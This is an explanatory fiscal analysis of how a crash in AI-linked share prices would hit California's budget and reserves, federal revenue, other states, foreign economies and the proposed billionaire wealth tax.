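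The rules also have a large exception, which lets the governor and legislature skip deposits and withdraw money in a budget emergency. A disaster counts as an emergency, and so does a year in which the state has too little money to match an earlier year's spending. Because the second test depends on past spending, the state can declare an emergency even during a boom if it has raised its spending enough.

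California withdrew a total of $12 billion from its rainy-day fund in 2024-25 and 2025-26 and skipped about $8.5 billion of deposits, leaving it about $20 billion smaller than it would otherwise have been. Income-tax revenue rose by nearly half over the three years to 2025-26.

### Why the reserves would fall short

The state has about $20 billion in reserves that it can use for any purpose. Under the governor's May plan, the rainy-day fund would hold about $15 billion of this by June 2027, and a smaller account for unexpected costs would hold $4.5 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office now expects the rainy-day fund to hold nearly $26 billion by June 2028, about 11 percent of General Fund revenue.

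In the crash scenario, three years of $30 billion deficits would total $90 billion. The fund would cover less than one of those years, and probably less still, because deposits would shrink if revenue collapsed in 2027. The state can also withdraw only half of the required savings in the first year of an emergency, or about $13 billion of the $26 billion. It can withdraw discretionary deposits, which the legislature makes by choice, at any time.

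After using its reserves, the state would normally turn to the short-term measures that lawmakers used in earlier shortfalls, but many of those are already in use. In February, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) listed $28.3 billion of such borrowing since 2023-24. The total includes $4.5 billion of loans from special-purpose funds, $6.8 billion of tax credits that businesses could not use and will claim later, and $1.6 billion of state wages moved into the next fiscal year. The governor had proposed another $5.6 billion. In a crash, the state would have to repay part of this borrowing while looking for new money.

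The LAO concludes that the state would almost certainly have to make large permanent cuts or raise taxes within a couple of years. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, called the budget "overextended", according to KQED's *California Budget Analyst Warns Stock Market Crash Poses Risk of Ballooning Deficit*.

The earlier boom explains much of this. Lawmakers had surpluses of $47 billion to commit in June 2021 and $55 billion in June 2022, and used about $39 billion and $36 billion of them for one-time purposes. But the Legislative Analyst's Office notes that they also approved new permanent programmes. The state expected the cost of those in the 2021-22 budget to rise from $3.4 billion to $12.4 billion within a few years as they expanded. Together with permanent additions in neighbouring budgets, the cost was on course to reach about $25 billion a year by 2025-26, by which time the surpluses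 had gone.

### The dispute over boom revenue

In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office told lawmakers it was "not safe to bet" that AI enthusiasm would last. It forecast an $18 billion deficit for 2026-27, assuming that income tax revenue would weaken. Governor Gavin Newsom's January 2026 budget projected a deficit of only about $3 billion. The office attributed the difference mainly to the governor's higher revenue forecast, which it said left out the strong risk of a market downturn.

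According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the administration's revenue estimate was almost $30 billion higher than the LAO's over three fiscal years. The school and reserve formulas offset about half of any such difference, leaving about $15 billion, which matches the gap between the two deficit estimates.

Newsom's side had a reasonable case. Joe Stephenshaw, the state's finance director, said the January plan funded existing programmes and added no new ones, according to the California School Boards Association's *State's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst highly critical of Governor's proposed budget*. By May his department also expected the boom to fade, with realised capital gains falling to 5 percent of personal income by 2031. It assumed that share prices would grow more slowly, but not that they would crash.

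The governor's revenue forecast initially proved closer than the LAO's. By May, so much tax had come in that the LAO had raised its forecast by more than $50 billion in six months, from almost $30 billion below the governor's January figure to $25 billion above it. If the legislature had followed the LAO's forecast in January, it would have looked for $18 billion of savings or taxes, much of which the year's actual revenue made unnecessary.

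The two sides then agreed on the forecast for the immediate budget but disagreed about what to do with the money. Newsom's *May Revision — 2026-27* put $9.7 billion into a previously unused holding account, which lawmakers had created in 2024 to stop the state from overspending a surplus. The administration presented the deposit as an alternative to higher spending in the coming year. The LAO replied that there was no surplus to hold, because the plan would withdraw the same $9.7 billion a year later to balance the 2027-28 budget. It advised lawmakers to put $20 billion into the rainy-day fund instead, even if that required more cuts or higher taxes.

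In June Newsom signed a budget that he said would balance the state's finances for two years and halve later deficits. Yu reports that the budget relied largely on AI revenue to delay major health-care cuts, especially for undocumented immigrants. Since then revenue has again exceeded projections, and the LAO's revenue forecast for the current year is nearly $15 billion higher than the June budget assumed.

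The two offices are partly answering different questions. Suppose revenue will be $250 billion if the boom lasts and $215 billion if it breaks, and the chance of a break is one in three. The most likely result is $250 billion. The average result is lower:

$250 billion − ⅓ × $35 billion = about $238 billion

If a crash has a one-in-three chance, a forecast of the most likely result will be right two times out of three and $35 billion too high the third time, while a forecast of the average will never be exactly right. The LAO's main forecast is closer to an average, so a year of strong revenue doesn't prove it wrong. But it is also hard to tell whether the forecast is too cautious, because nobody knows the chance of a crash. If the chance were one in ten, the average would be $246.5 billion, and the case for large cuts now would be much weaker.

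If the state budgets for $250 billion and the boom ends, it has to find large savings quickly, perhaps in a recession. If it budgets for $238 billion and the boom lasts, it has $12 billion to save or spend a year later, but some people will have lost services in the meantime, and a year is a long time to go without health insurance. Even so, the LAO seems right about how to use the money, although it was wrong about when revenue would fall. Lawmakers had the extra billions available in May and could have rebuilt the fund without betting on a crash.

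### What the state could do

A larger reserve is the most direct protection. At 20 percent of revenue, or $50 billion in the $250 billion example, the rainy-day fund would cover a little over half of three years of $30 billion deficits. According to GrowSF's *14 State Ballot Measures* (2026), a voter guide from a San Francisco advocacy group, the LAO similarly expected the new rules to cover about half of future shortfalls, compared with a third under the old rules, and recommended a cap of 50 percent. The LAO has found that revenue losses over a few bad years can total half or more of one year's General Fund revenue, which would explain the higher cap.

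The fund would take years to reach even 20 percent. If it started from the $26 billion expected in June 2028 and received $5.6 billion a year, it would reach $50 billion after a little over four more boom years. A crash during 2027 would come well before that.

Proposition 2 removes one obstacle to saving. California limits how much tax revenue the state can spend each year, and until now money placed in reserves counted as spending under that limit. This discouraged saving during booms, when the state was closest to the limit. Now a deposit into the rainy-day fund counts only when the state takes the money out.

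Opponents said that larger reserves would only encourage state leaders to spend more, according to CalMatters' *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026). Recent experience partly supports this, since lawmakers withdrew savings during a boom to avoid cuts. Proposition 2 kept the same definition of an emergency, so a future governor could make similar withdrawals. Saving in good years also leaves less money for current needs. The California Budget & Policy Center notes that the state could spend temporary revenue on temporary needs, such as food banks after federal cuts, and that federal cuts don't count as an emergency that would let the state draw on the fund.

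Spending cuts would close the existing gap before a crash made it larger. For 2027-28 the state needs about $6 billion of savings or new revenue to eliminate the $2 billion shortfall and leave about $4 billion in the account for unexpected costs. The later deficits would be much harder to close. Petek said that closing a $15 billion gap would mean undoing nearly every expansion of services since 2019-20, including Medi-Cal for undocumented immigrant adults. The alternative would be a new tax bigger than the existing higher rates on top earners.

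Lawmakers have mostly avoided that choice. The May plan listed $14 billion of measures to balance the budget, including more than $9 billion of new borrowing and skipped deposits. Less than $3 billion came from changes to spending, and part of that only moved costs to other funds.

A broader tax base would make revenue steadier, and the May plan proposed some steps toward one. It would charge sales tax on software that customers download or use over the internet, as many other states do, and permanently limit companies' tax credits. Together these changes would raise about $2.6 billion a year for the General Fund, about a sixth of the $15 billion deficit. *Lacking Fundamental Reforms, California’s Fiscal Outlook Is Still Dismal*, from the free-market Pacific Research Institute, warns that income-tax revenue would decline significantly in a major correction and calls for deeper reform. The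 California Budget & Policy Center's *2026-27 Fiscal Outlook Underscores Need for Strong Ongoing Revenues* agrees that the boom revenue comes from a small number of wealthy investors, but sees this as a sign of an unequal economy and calls for more permanent revenue.

### Should the state accept volatile taxes?

High taxes on top incomes make revenue volatile, and the shortfalls tend to come when people most need public services. Defenders of these taxes reply that the taxes raise more money over a full cycle of boom and crash, and that saving in good years can help cover the shortfalls.

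This hypothetical example covers six good years and four bad ones under two taxes, one that falls mainly on top incomes and one that falls on a broad base.

| | Tax on top incomes | Tax on a broad base |
|---|---|---|
| Each good year | $30 billion | $18 billion |
| Each bad year | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Ten-year total | $220 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly spending it can support | $22 billion | $17.2 billion |

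If the state saves $8 billion in each good year and withdraws $12 billion from those savings in each bad one, the volatile tax supports $4.8 billion more spending every year, including the bad years. If the state instead spends the full $30 billion in good years, it faces a $20 billion shortfall in the first bad year.

California's history fits the claim that the volatile tax raises more, though it can't prove it. Income tax revenue fell by a quarter after its 2021 peak, to $102 billion, but that was still almost twice the peak of $54 billion before the financial crisis. Californians' total income roughly doubled over the same years, so even at its low, revenue had almost kept up with the economy. This was partly because voters approved higher rates on top earners in 2012. Those rates have raised more than $104 billion since then, according to a passage in the California Secretary of State's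 *Text of Proposed Laws* (2026) written by supporters of making them permanent.

The argument depends on the state saving, and California saves less than the example requires. Under the new rule, in a year with $30 billion of gains tax, the state puts $3.75 billion of it into the rainy-day fund, less than half of the $8 billion needed. An equal amount goes to debts such as pensions, which lowers the state's future costs but provides no cash in a crash. A governor can suspend the deposit into the fund by declaring an emergency, but cannot suspend the debt payment.

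## How exposed are the US federal government, other states and other countries?

In a crash, the federal government would lose more money than California would, but a much smaller share of its revenue. It can borrow to cover the loss, but it already borrows about a quarter of what it spends, and a crash would add to a deficit of about $2 trillion.

### The direct federal loss

Capital-gains tax brings in about 4 percent of federal revenue, if the gains of 2025, some 30 percent below the 2021 record, bear the same average rate as those of 2021:

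$2,074 billion × 0.70 = $1,452 billion of gains

$1,452 billion × 16% = $232 billion of tax

$232 billion ÷ $5,600 billion = 4.1% of federal revenue

Realised gains fell 58 percent after 2000. The same fall now would cost:

$232 billion × 58% = $135 billion a year

That is 2.4 percent of revenue and would add about 7 percent to the $1.9 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office projected for fiscal 2026. A fall of 71 percent, as after 2007, would cost $165 billion. Gains may well be higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would make the potential loss larger.

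Lower tax on stock-based pay would add little to federal losses in a crash. Based on California's tax withholding, its large technology companies appear to give employees around $140 billion of taxable stock a year. If share prices fell 30 percent, that pay would shrink by $42 billion, and the Treasury would lose about $15.5 billion of income tax at the top rate of 37 percent. But the companies would also have $42 billion less to deduct from their profits, so they would owe almost $9 billion more in corporation tax at the 21 percent rate. The net loss would be about $7 billion, or up to twice that if many of the companies have no taxable profit.

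The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) yearly estimates of economic risks to the federal budget are of little use for judging the effects of a crash. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) tests four scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036. Earlier editions tested slightly slower growth in productivity and the labour force, and slightly higher inflation and interest rates. Judging by their modest totals, the 2026 scenarios appear to be similar, and probably don't include a fall in share prices. A loss of $135 billion a year would add up to more than $379 billion within three years.

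### How much less would shareholders spend?

The rest of the federal cost would come through the wider economy, in what economists call second-round effects. Shareholders who feel poorer would spend less and companies would stop building data centres, so profits and employment would fall. The government would then collect less tax on wages and profits, while more people would claim unemployment benefit, food aid and Medicaid.

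The first link is the wealth effect, the change in household spending for each dollar of wealth gained or lost. The highest estimate is six times the lowest.

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, has the highest estimate of how much share wealth raises spending. Its lead US economist, Bernard Yaros, estimated that an extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010, according to Ma (2025), in *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*. The same article gives the effect as 0.05 percent more spending for each 1 percent more share wealth, which works out at only about 2 cents on the dollar. Yaros probably meant 5 cents, because he credited a year of gains in technology shares with nearly $250 billion of spending, and JPMorgan put the gains on 30 AI-linked shares over a similar period at more than $5 trillion. JPMorgan estimated the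 extra spending at about $180 billion, or 3.6 cents on the dollar.

Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, uses 3 cents, which he describes as close to the usual estimate. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimates 2 cents for each dollar of lost net worth, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). The consultancy RSM has the lowest estimates. Its *The Real Economy* gives 1.2 to 1.7 cents in one version and about 0.8 cents in another, which relies on a Federal Reserve Board study.

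If share prices fell 30 percent, as the S&P 500's yearly average did after 2000, American households would lose almost $20 trillion of their $65 trillion in shares and funds. The last column of the table assumes that each dollar of lost spending costs the federal government 25 cents. About 17.5 cents of that is lost tax revenue, since federal revenue is 17.5 percent of economic output, and the rest is a rough allowance for extra spending on benefits.

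| Estimate | Spending lost per $1 of share wealth | Fall in yearly spending | Federal cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM, lowest | 0.8 cents | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| RSM, highest | 1.7 cents | $340 billion | $85 billion |
| Zandi | 2 cents | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| Baker | 3 cents | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| JPMorgan | 3.6 cents | $720 billion | $180 billion |
| Oxford Economics | 5 cents | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |

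Much of the disagreement is about who owns the shares. RSM calculates its higher range from the spending habits of separate income groups, and rich people spend the smallest part of each extra dollar. The founder whose stake dropped by $11.9 billion is unlikely to cut everyday spending. Zandi, however, points out that many shareholders are older people with no wages, who watch their portfolios closely. Yaros expects the effect to grow as more Americans retire.

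Two central banks also find that it has grown. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, combine data on household wealth, shareholdings and spending habits, and find that the response of spending to share wealth has strengthened over time. They then apply it to falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and project drops in spending that are large by historical standards. The Banque de France (2026) describes the wealth effect as a source of both dynamism and vulnerability for the American economy. Two of its economists attribute about half of American consumption in 2025 to the stock boom, according to Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*. (They must mean half of its growth.)

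The 5-cent figure seems too high for a boom whose gains went so heavily to the richest 1 percent, and 0.8 cents seems too low for a country where retirees own so much stock. About 2 or 3 cents is a reasonable middle. The table also counts only the change in shareholders' own spending. A waiter who loses a job because diners stay home spends less too, and RSM estimates that these knock-on effects raise the total by about three-quarters.

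### When the building stops

Baker also expects AI investment in the United States, which he puts at $430 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of output, to fall to nearly nothing if the bubble bursts. He estimates that this and the drop in household spending would together cut demand by 3 to 4 percent of output and raise unemployment by 2 to 3 percentage points, which he calls a very severe recession.

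His investment figure probably overstates the damage at home. Many of the chips in American data centres come from Asia, so when a cloud company cancels an order, part of the loss falls on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Investment is also unlikely to fall to zero. Redwood forecasts a 10 percent fall in 2028, Ma reported, which would be perhaps $100 billion.

Construction is more likely to stop suddenly where debt paid for it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies invested in one another, and found about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue, according to *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026). If one company in such a chain can't pay, its supplier earns less than forecast, and loans based on that forecast lose value.

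An end to the building might raise corporation tax revenue at first, because companies would lose the immediate deductions for new equipment that have reduced receipts during the boom. If a profitable cloud company cancels $100 billion of chip purchases, its taxable profit rises by $100 billion and it owes $21 billion more. If the chipmaker would have earned $60 billion on the order, its tax falls by at most $12.6 billion. The Treasury gains more than $8 billion, provided that the cloud company still has profits from advertising or online shopping to tax. A start-up with no profits would owe nothing either way. In a general recession, profits would fall in every industry, and the lost tax would soon outweigh the gain.

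### Which loss is larger?

Fitch, a credit-rating agency, modelled a crash in which American share prices fall 35 percent in six months and prices elsewhere fall 15 percent. US output then shrinks by 0.6 percent in 2027, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. Fitch does not treat this as its main forecast. If the economy would otherwise have grown by about 2 percent, output ends up 2.6 percent lower than it would have been:

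2.6% × $32 trillion = $830 billion of lost output

$830 billion × 25% = about $210 billion of federal cost a year

The direct loss, including stock-based pay, is a little over $140 billion. Realised gains are not part of economic output, so the two can be added:

$1.9 trillion + $0.14 trillion + $0.21 trillion = $2.25 trillion

The deficit would rise from 5.8 percent of output to about 7 percent. The second round would be the larger part by about half.

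That ranking holds only if there is a recession. With RSM's low estimates of the wealth effect and Redwood's 10 percent fall in investment, the second round costs only $65 billion to $110 billion a year, less than the lost tax on gains. The 2022 slump was of this milder kind.

Jobs matter so much because taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). That is roughly $3.7 trillion, so a 3.6 percent fall in labour taxes would cost the Treasury as much as a 58 percent fall in realised gains. Wenger is concerned with AI succeeding and replacing workers, but mass layoffs would reduce labour tax revenue whether they followed a boom or a crash.

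### Would lower interest rates pay for it?

In most recessions the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, which lets the government borrow more cheaply. Fitch expects weaker demand and lower inflation to give central banks room to cut rates. 金融界's *惠誉评级压力情景显示AI市场崩盘或致美股半年跌35%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fitch scenario, puts the American cut at 3.25 percentage points. AI software wrote that summary, so the figure may be unreliable.

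The federal government owes investors about $32 trillion, roughly the size of a year's output. About a fifth of that is in Treasury bills, which mature within a year and so take on the new interest rate quickly:

$32 trillion × 20% × 3.25% = about $210 billion a year

On these numbers, the interest savings would cancel the whole second round. A 1-point cut in interest rates would save only about $65 billion. The rest of the debt is in longer-term bonds, which have fixed rates until they mature, so savings there would take years.

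The saving also depends on what causes the crash. Share prices fell in 2022 largely because the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, and the government's interest bill nearly doubled between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2023. Something similar could happen again. In early December 2026, traders expected another rate rise within days, and Landymore reports that the IMF is separately worried about rising yields on government bonds. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a separate scenario of trouble in the commodity and bond markets. If high yields bring down AI shares, the government loses tax revenue while paying more interest.

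In February the Congressional Budget Office assumed that the Federal Reserve would cut its rate during 2026. If a crash led to lower rates, part of the saving might therefore only bring federal interest costs back towards that projection.

Baker thinks the worry about federal debt is misplaced whether or not AI is a bubble. He argues that if the bubble bursts, interest rates will fall and unemployment will be the urgent problem. If there is no bubble, the profits that investors expect can only come from much faster growth. He calculates that productivity growth 1 percentage point a year faster would raise output in 2036 to $42.8 trillion, from the $38.8 trillion that CBO projects. An extra $1 trillion of borrowing every year for a decade would then cost $350 billion to $400 billion a year in interest, about a tenth of the extra $4 trillion of income.

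The argument works well for the two cases he considers, but it leaves out a third. AI shares could crash because profits come late or competition gives most of the benefit to customers, while an energy shock or heavy borrowing keeps interest rates high. The government would then go several years without cheap debt or fast growth.

Even so, a crash would add less to federal debt than the existing gap between spending and revenue. A loss of $350 billion a year for three years would add about 3 percent of output to the debt. Without a crash, CBO expects debt to rise from 101 to 120 percent of output by 2036. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* calculates that keeping the debt at its 2025 share of output until 2056 would take permanent tax rises or spending cuts of about $707 billion a year, starting in 2027. That is 14 percent of federal tax revenue and about twice the yearly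 loss from the crash.

### Other American states

States generally have to balance their budgets, so what they did with boom revenue matters more for them than for the federal government. Four states handle that revenue in quite different ways.

| State | What happens to revenue from a boom | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Capital-gains tax above a yearly limit normally pays for school buildings | Lawmakers can lift the limit |
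| Massachusetts | Most capital-gains tax above a threshold goes into the reserve | A long slump stops the deposits |
| New York | The governor and legislature choose how much to save | Saving depends on who is in office |
| Utah | Regular stress tests compare possible losses with savings | The tests model recessions, not share prices |

Washington State taxes large capital gains, mostly on shares and businesses. The tax raised about $790 million in its first year, on gains made in 2022, and about $430 million in its second. To keep these swings out of the main budget, the law reserves a fixed amount for education each year and sends everything above it to school construction, a one-time expense that doesn't commit the state to the same spending in later years.

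In 2026 lawmakers suspended the arrangement. Makings (2026), in *Slower economic activity reduces the revenue forecast, but the budget outlook improves*, explains that the budget redirected all the capital-gains tax of the two fiscal years from July 2025 to June 2027 into the funds that pay for everyday spending. The limits would have been $539 million and $555 million. Lawmakers expected to gain $395 million from the change, but by June the state's forecasters put the figure at $1,385 million:

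Expected when lawmakers passed the budget: $539m + $555m + $395m = $1,489 million

Expected in June: $539m + $555m + $1,385m = $2,479 million

Washington State's forecast for its small capital-gains tax rose by two-thirds in a few months. The state now expects about $1.2 billion a year from the tax, and a 58 percent fall would cost it around $720 million a year. Makings estimates that the state will have $841 million left at the end of its two-year budget period, so a single bad year would use up most of it. Without some favourable accounting assumptions, the balance is already −$246 million. The June forecast also cut ordinary revenue for the same two years by $427 million because of a slower economy, but the unexpected rise in capital-gains revenue hid the fall.

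Massachusetts makes it harder to spend the extra tax revenue from a boom. It sets a threshold for capital-gains tax, originally $1 billion and rising with the economy, and puts 90 percent of any excess into the state's Stabilization Fund. The rest goes towards pensions and health care for retired staff. Suppose the threshold is $1.5 billion and the tax brings in $2.7 billion. A 58 percent fall would leave $1.13 billion. Revenue would drop by almost $1.6 billion, but the everyday budget would be short by only $370 million, because it had never used more than $1.5 billion of the tax. Deposits into the Stabilization Fund would stop, but by then it would hold those from earlier years.

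New York relies more on political choice, with its governor and legislature deciding how much to put aside. They used the pandemic boom to build reserves of about $20 billion, roughly 15 percent of yearly operating spending. The state needs these reserves because Wall Street provides close to a fifth of its tax revenue, much of it through bonuses that firms pay early in the year. If share prices fell sharply in the autumn, New York would probably lose revenue by the following spring, well before tax returns came in.

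Utah has much less technology wealth to tax than California, but it has one of the more careful systems for checking its own risks. A 2018 law requires the legislature's analysts to produce a revenue volatility report, a long-term budget and a stress test in turn over a repeating three-year cycle. The latest test, the Utah Office of the Legislative Fiscal Analyst's *FY 2026 Budget Stress Testing*, uses four economic scenarios bought from Moody's Analytics. The harshest is a recession in which the state's output falls 2 percent and unemployment reaches almost 7 percent, with a 4 percent chance of a worse outcome.

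Over five years that recession would cost about $7.5 billion in lost revenue, mostly income tax, and extra spending, mostly on Medicaid. The analysts found about $11.1 billion of buffers, which they sort by how hard they are to use. The easy ones have become a smaller share of the total, partly because Utah now puts less cash into roads and buildings. In a bad year the state could borrow for such projects and use the cash elsewhere, so it treats that money as a working rainy-day fund.

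The analysts also found a flaw in their earlier tests, which assumed that revenue in a normal economy would stay flat after the first two years. Because revenue would actually grow, the tests underestimated how much would be lost in a recession. The analysts now forecast revenue for normal years the same way they do for recession years.

Utah's three adverse scenarios are all recessions, one of them with high inflation. The remaining gap is a fall in share prices without job losses, as in 2022. This may not matter much for Utah, but if California had used the same method, it would have missed the slump that cost it the most in recent history.

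### Other countries

An AI crash would reach other countries by two routes. Their own shareholders would lose money, and their exporters would lose customers.

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, tested a fall of about a third in share prices in its November 2025 outlook. By a rough estimate, the loss of capital-gains tax alone would be bearable. The tax brings in about £14 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of government receipts, so a 58 percent fall in its revenue would cost about £8 billion. The loss would also be delayed, because someone who sells shares in May 2026 has until 31 January 2028 to pay the tax. The government could still be collecting tax on boom-time gains more than a year after a crash. As in the United States, a recession would do more harm than the lost tax on gains.

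Exporters would suffer more. In the Fitch scenario, Canada and Mexico each lose more than 2 percent of output because they sell so much to the United States. According to a summary by 金融界, China and the euro area each lose about 0.8 percentage points of growth. World growth falls below 1 percent in 2027.

The IMF has become gloomier over the year. In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) cited a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares lowers world growth by 0.4 percent, and estimated that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the internet boom. In October the IMF modelled a full crash in which AI disappoints, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower in that scenario, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The IMF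 says this is not a forecast and gives no probability. The October figure is larger partly because the IMF assumed a bigger crash.

South Korea's budget is the most exposed. Its exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, 凤凰网 reports, as the world's data centres bought memory chips. Chipmakers pay corporation tax on the profits from those sales. South Korea taxes gains on listed shares only for large shareholders, so its budget depends much more on chipmakers' profits than on their share prices.

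The last chip slump gives an idea of how much tax revenue South Korea could lose in another. Memory chip prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung Electronics, usually one of the country's largest taxpayers, made a loss in its main business and paid no corporation tax in 2024. Corporation tax receipts fell 40 percent, from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion in 2024. That accounted for 70 percent of the fall in total tax revenue over the same two years, which was about 59 trillion won.

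Korean companies pay most of the tax on their profits the following year. The 2026 boom will therefore raise tax revenue in 2027 even if chip orders have stopped by then, in which case the shortfall would appear in 2028.

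## What would a crash do to the receipts of a wealth tax?

The amount owed under a wealth tax depends on what people's assets are worth on a set day. If share prices crash before that day, the government collects less almost at once. If they crash afterwards, the owners still owe the full amount and have to pay it out of much smaller fortunes.

In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires, by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the count of 9 November, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The tax would have tested how a crash affects receipts, because the state would have valued every billionaire's fortune on 31 December, at the end of a quarter in which Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value and then recovered part of it.

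### Two dates and five instalments

The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, even if they left later that year. The amount would have depended on their net worth on 31 December, and payment would have been due with the income tax return in April 2027.

A crash before the end of the year would have cost the state $50 million for every $1 billion that a fortune lost. Jensen Huang was about $97 billion poorer on paper in November than in early October. If that loss had held until 31 December, his tax bill would have been about $4.85 billion lower.

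Tax bills for people just above $1 billion would have been much more sensitive to share prices, because the tax applied to the whole fortune, not only the part above the threshold. The rate rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion, to avoid a sudden $50 million bill at the threshold. Someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. If that person's shares had lost $50 million, less than 5 percent of the fortune, the rate would have dropped to 2.5 percent and the bill to about $26 million.

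Taxpayers could pay at once or in five equal yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance, under the text published by the California Secretary of State. For a bill of $1 billion, the payments would be:

| Year | Tax | Charge on the unpaid balance | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| 2028 | $200 million | $60 million | $260 million |
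| 2029 | $200 million | $45 million | $245 million |
| 2030 | $200 million | $30 million | $230 million |
| 2031 | $200 million | $15 million | $215 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $150 million | $1,150 million |

An owner who expected the shares to grow by more than 7.5 percent a year would gain by paying late. The state would also gain from the delay, as long as the taxpayer could still pay in 2031.

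### When prices fall after the valuation date

A founder with $20 billion of listed shares on 31 December would owe $1 billion. If the share price halves before the founder pays, the founder still owes $1 billion, which is now 10 percent of the shares' value. After a fall of 77 percent, like Meta's in 2022, the bill would be 22 percent of their value.

A founder who has to sell shares to pay the bill also owes income tax on the sale. With a cost basis near zero, federal and state tax take 37.1 percent of the proceeds:

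$1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.371) = $1.59 billion of shares to sell

The sale would take 8 percent of the holding at the December price, or 16 percent if the price has halved. It would also bring California about $210 million of income tax on top of the wealth tax.

Selling enough shares to pay the tax could push prices down further. Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang were worth $948 billion on 1 July 2026, according to Boll and colleagues. At that value the four would together owe about $47 billion, four times the gains they realised in the previous seven years. Instalments would spread the sales over five years, but a crash would make all four want to delay selling at the same time.

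Anthropic listed in November, so the state would have valued its founders' stakes at the market price. A founder with a $20 billion stake would have owed $1 billion in April 2027, but a standard lock-up would bar the founders from selling until mid-May. The founder could have borrowed the first $200 million, but a fall in the share price during the lock-up would have made that loan harder to get. The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares would not have reduced the tax, because the measure ignored pledges that a charity could not legally enforce.

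Zuckerberg dealt with the problem in advance. He told Meta's board that he was considering selling his Palo Alto home, then agreed to stay in California for eight years unless circumstances changed, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax* (2026). In return, Meta planned a new class of non-voting shares. *Meta deal shields Zuckerberg from California wealth tax bill* (Almazora, 2026) explains that he could immediately sell a fifth of the shares he received, about 10 percent of his economic stake, without weakening his control.

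With a net worth of $220 billion, nearly all of it in Meta, he would have owed about $11 billion. Selling a tenth of his stake would raise $22 billion, or nearly $14 billion after income tax if his cost basis is close to zero, which is enough to pay the bill. But if Meta's shares halved between the valuation date and the sale, he would have only about $7 billion after tax, too little to cover what he owed.

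### Companies without a share price

The measure used a formula for private companies:

value = book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit over three years

Book value is a company's assets minus its debts, as shown in its accounts. Suppose a company has a book value of $2 billion and made profits of $100 million, $200 million and $300 million in the last three years. The average profit is $200 million, so the formula gives a value of $3.5 billion. An owner of 20 percent has a stake worth $700 million and owes no wealth tax.

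Now suppose investors bought shares a year ago at a price that valued the same company at $10 billion. The measure did not allow a value below the price of any funding round in the previous two years, unless the owner had clear and convincing evidence that the price was much too high. Without that evidence, the owner's stake is taxed as if it were worth $2 billion, and the tax is $100 million.

Many AI developers would fall under the funding-round rule, because the formula multiplies profits and they have none. In a crash, the rule would keep boom prices in the tax base for up to two years after the last round. The collapse of listed rivals would probably count as good evidence that a price was out of date, but each owner would have to argue the case separately, which would delay payment to the state.

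The rule on votes was harsher. For a private company, the state would presume that a founder's share of the company was at least as large as the founder's share of the votes. A founder with 10 percent of the shares and 53 percent of the votes would be taxed on 53 percent of the company unless the founder proved that this was a substantial overstatement. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, a voter guide from a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, objects that the valuation method could produce a taxable value of more than 100 percent of a company. In this example, if billionaires owned the other 90 percent of the shares, the state would begin by counting 143 percent.

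Owners with few listed shares could choose a deferral account instead. They qualified only if the tax was larger than the value of all their listed assets, so Anthropic's founders, with a $1 billion bill and $20 billion of listed shares, would not have. Someone in the account would pay 5 percent of whatever they later took out of the company, at its value then. For a founder whose only large asset is a $2 billion stake in a private company:

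| What happens before the founder sells | Tax due |
|---|---|
| The stake triples to $6 billion | $300 million |
| The stake is still worth $2 billion | $100 million |
| The stake falls to $400 million | $20 million |
| The company fails | Nothing |

The state would be in much the same position as an investor who owned 5 percent of the stake. This would solve the founder's problem but pass the risk of a crash to the state.

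### How much would it have raised?

The Legislative Analyst's Office expected tens of billions of dollars over several years. It declined to be more exact, partly because much of the wealth was in shares whose prices are always changing. Boll and colleagues estimated about $100 billion. Forbes listed 250 billionaires in California with $2.3 trillion on 1 July 2026, and the California Budget & Policy Center reports that the measure's authors assumed avoidance and evasion would remove a tenth of the tax base:

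$2.3 trillion × 5% × 90% = $103.5 billion

If share prices and private valuations had both fallen 30 percent before 31 December, the same calculation would give about $72 billion.

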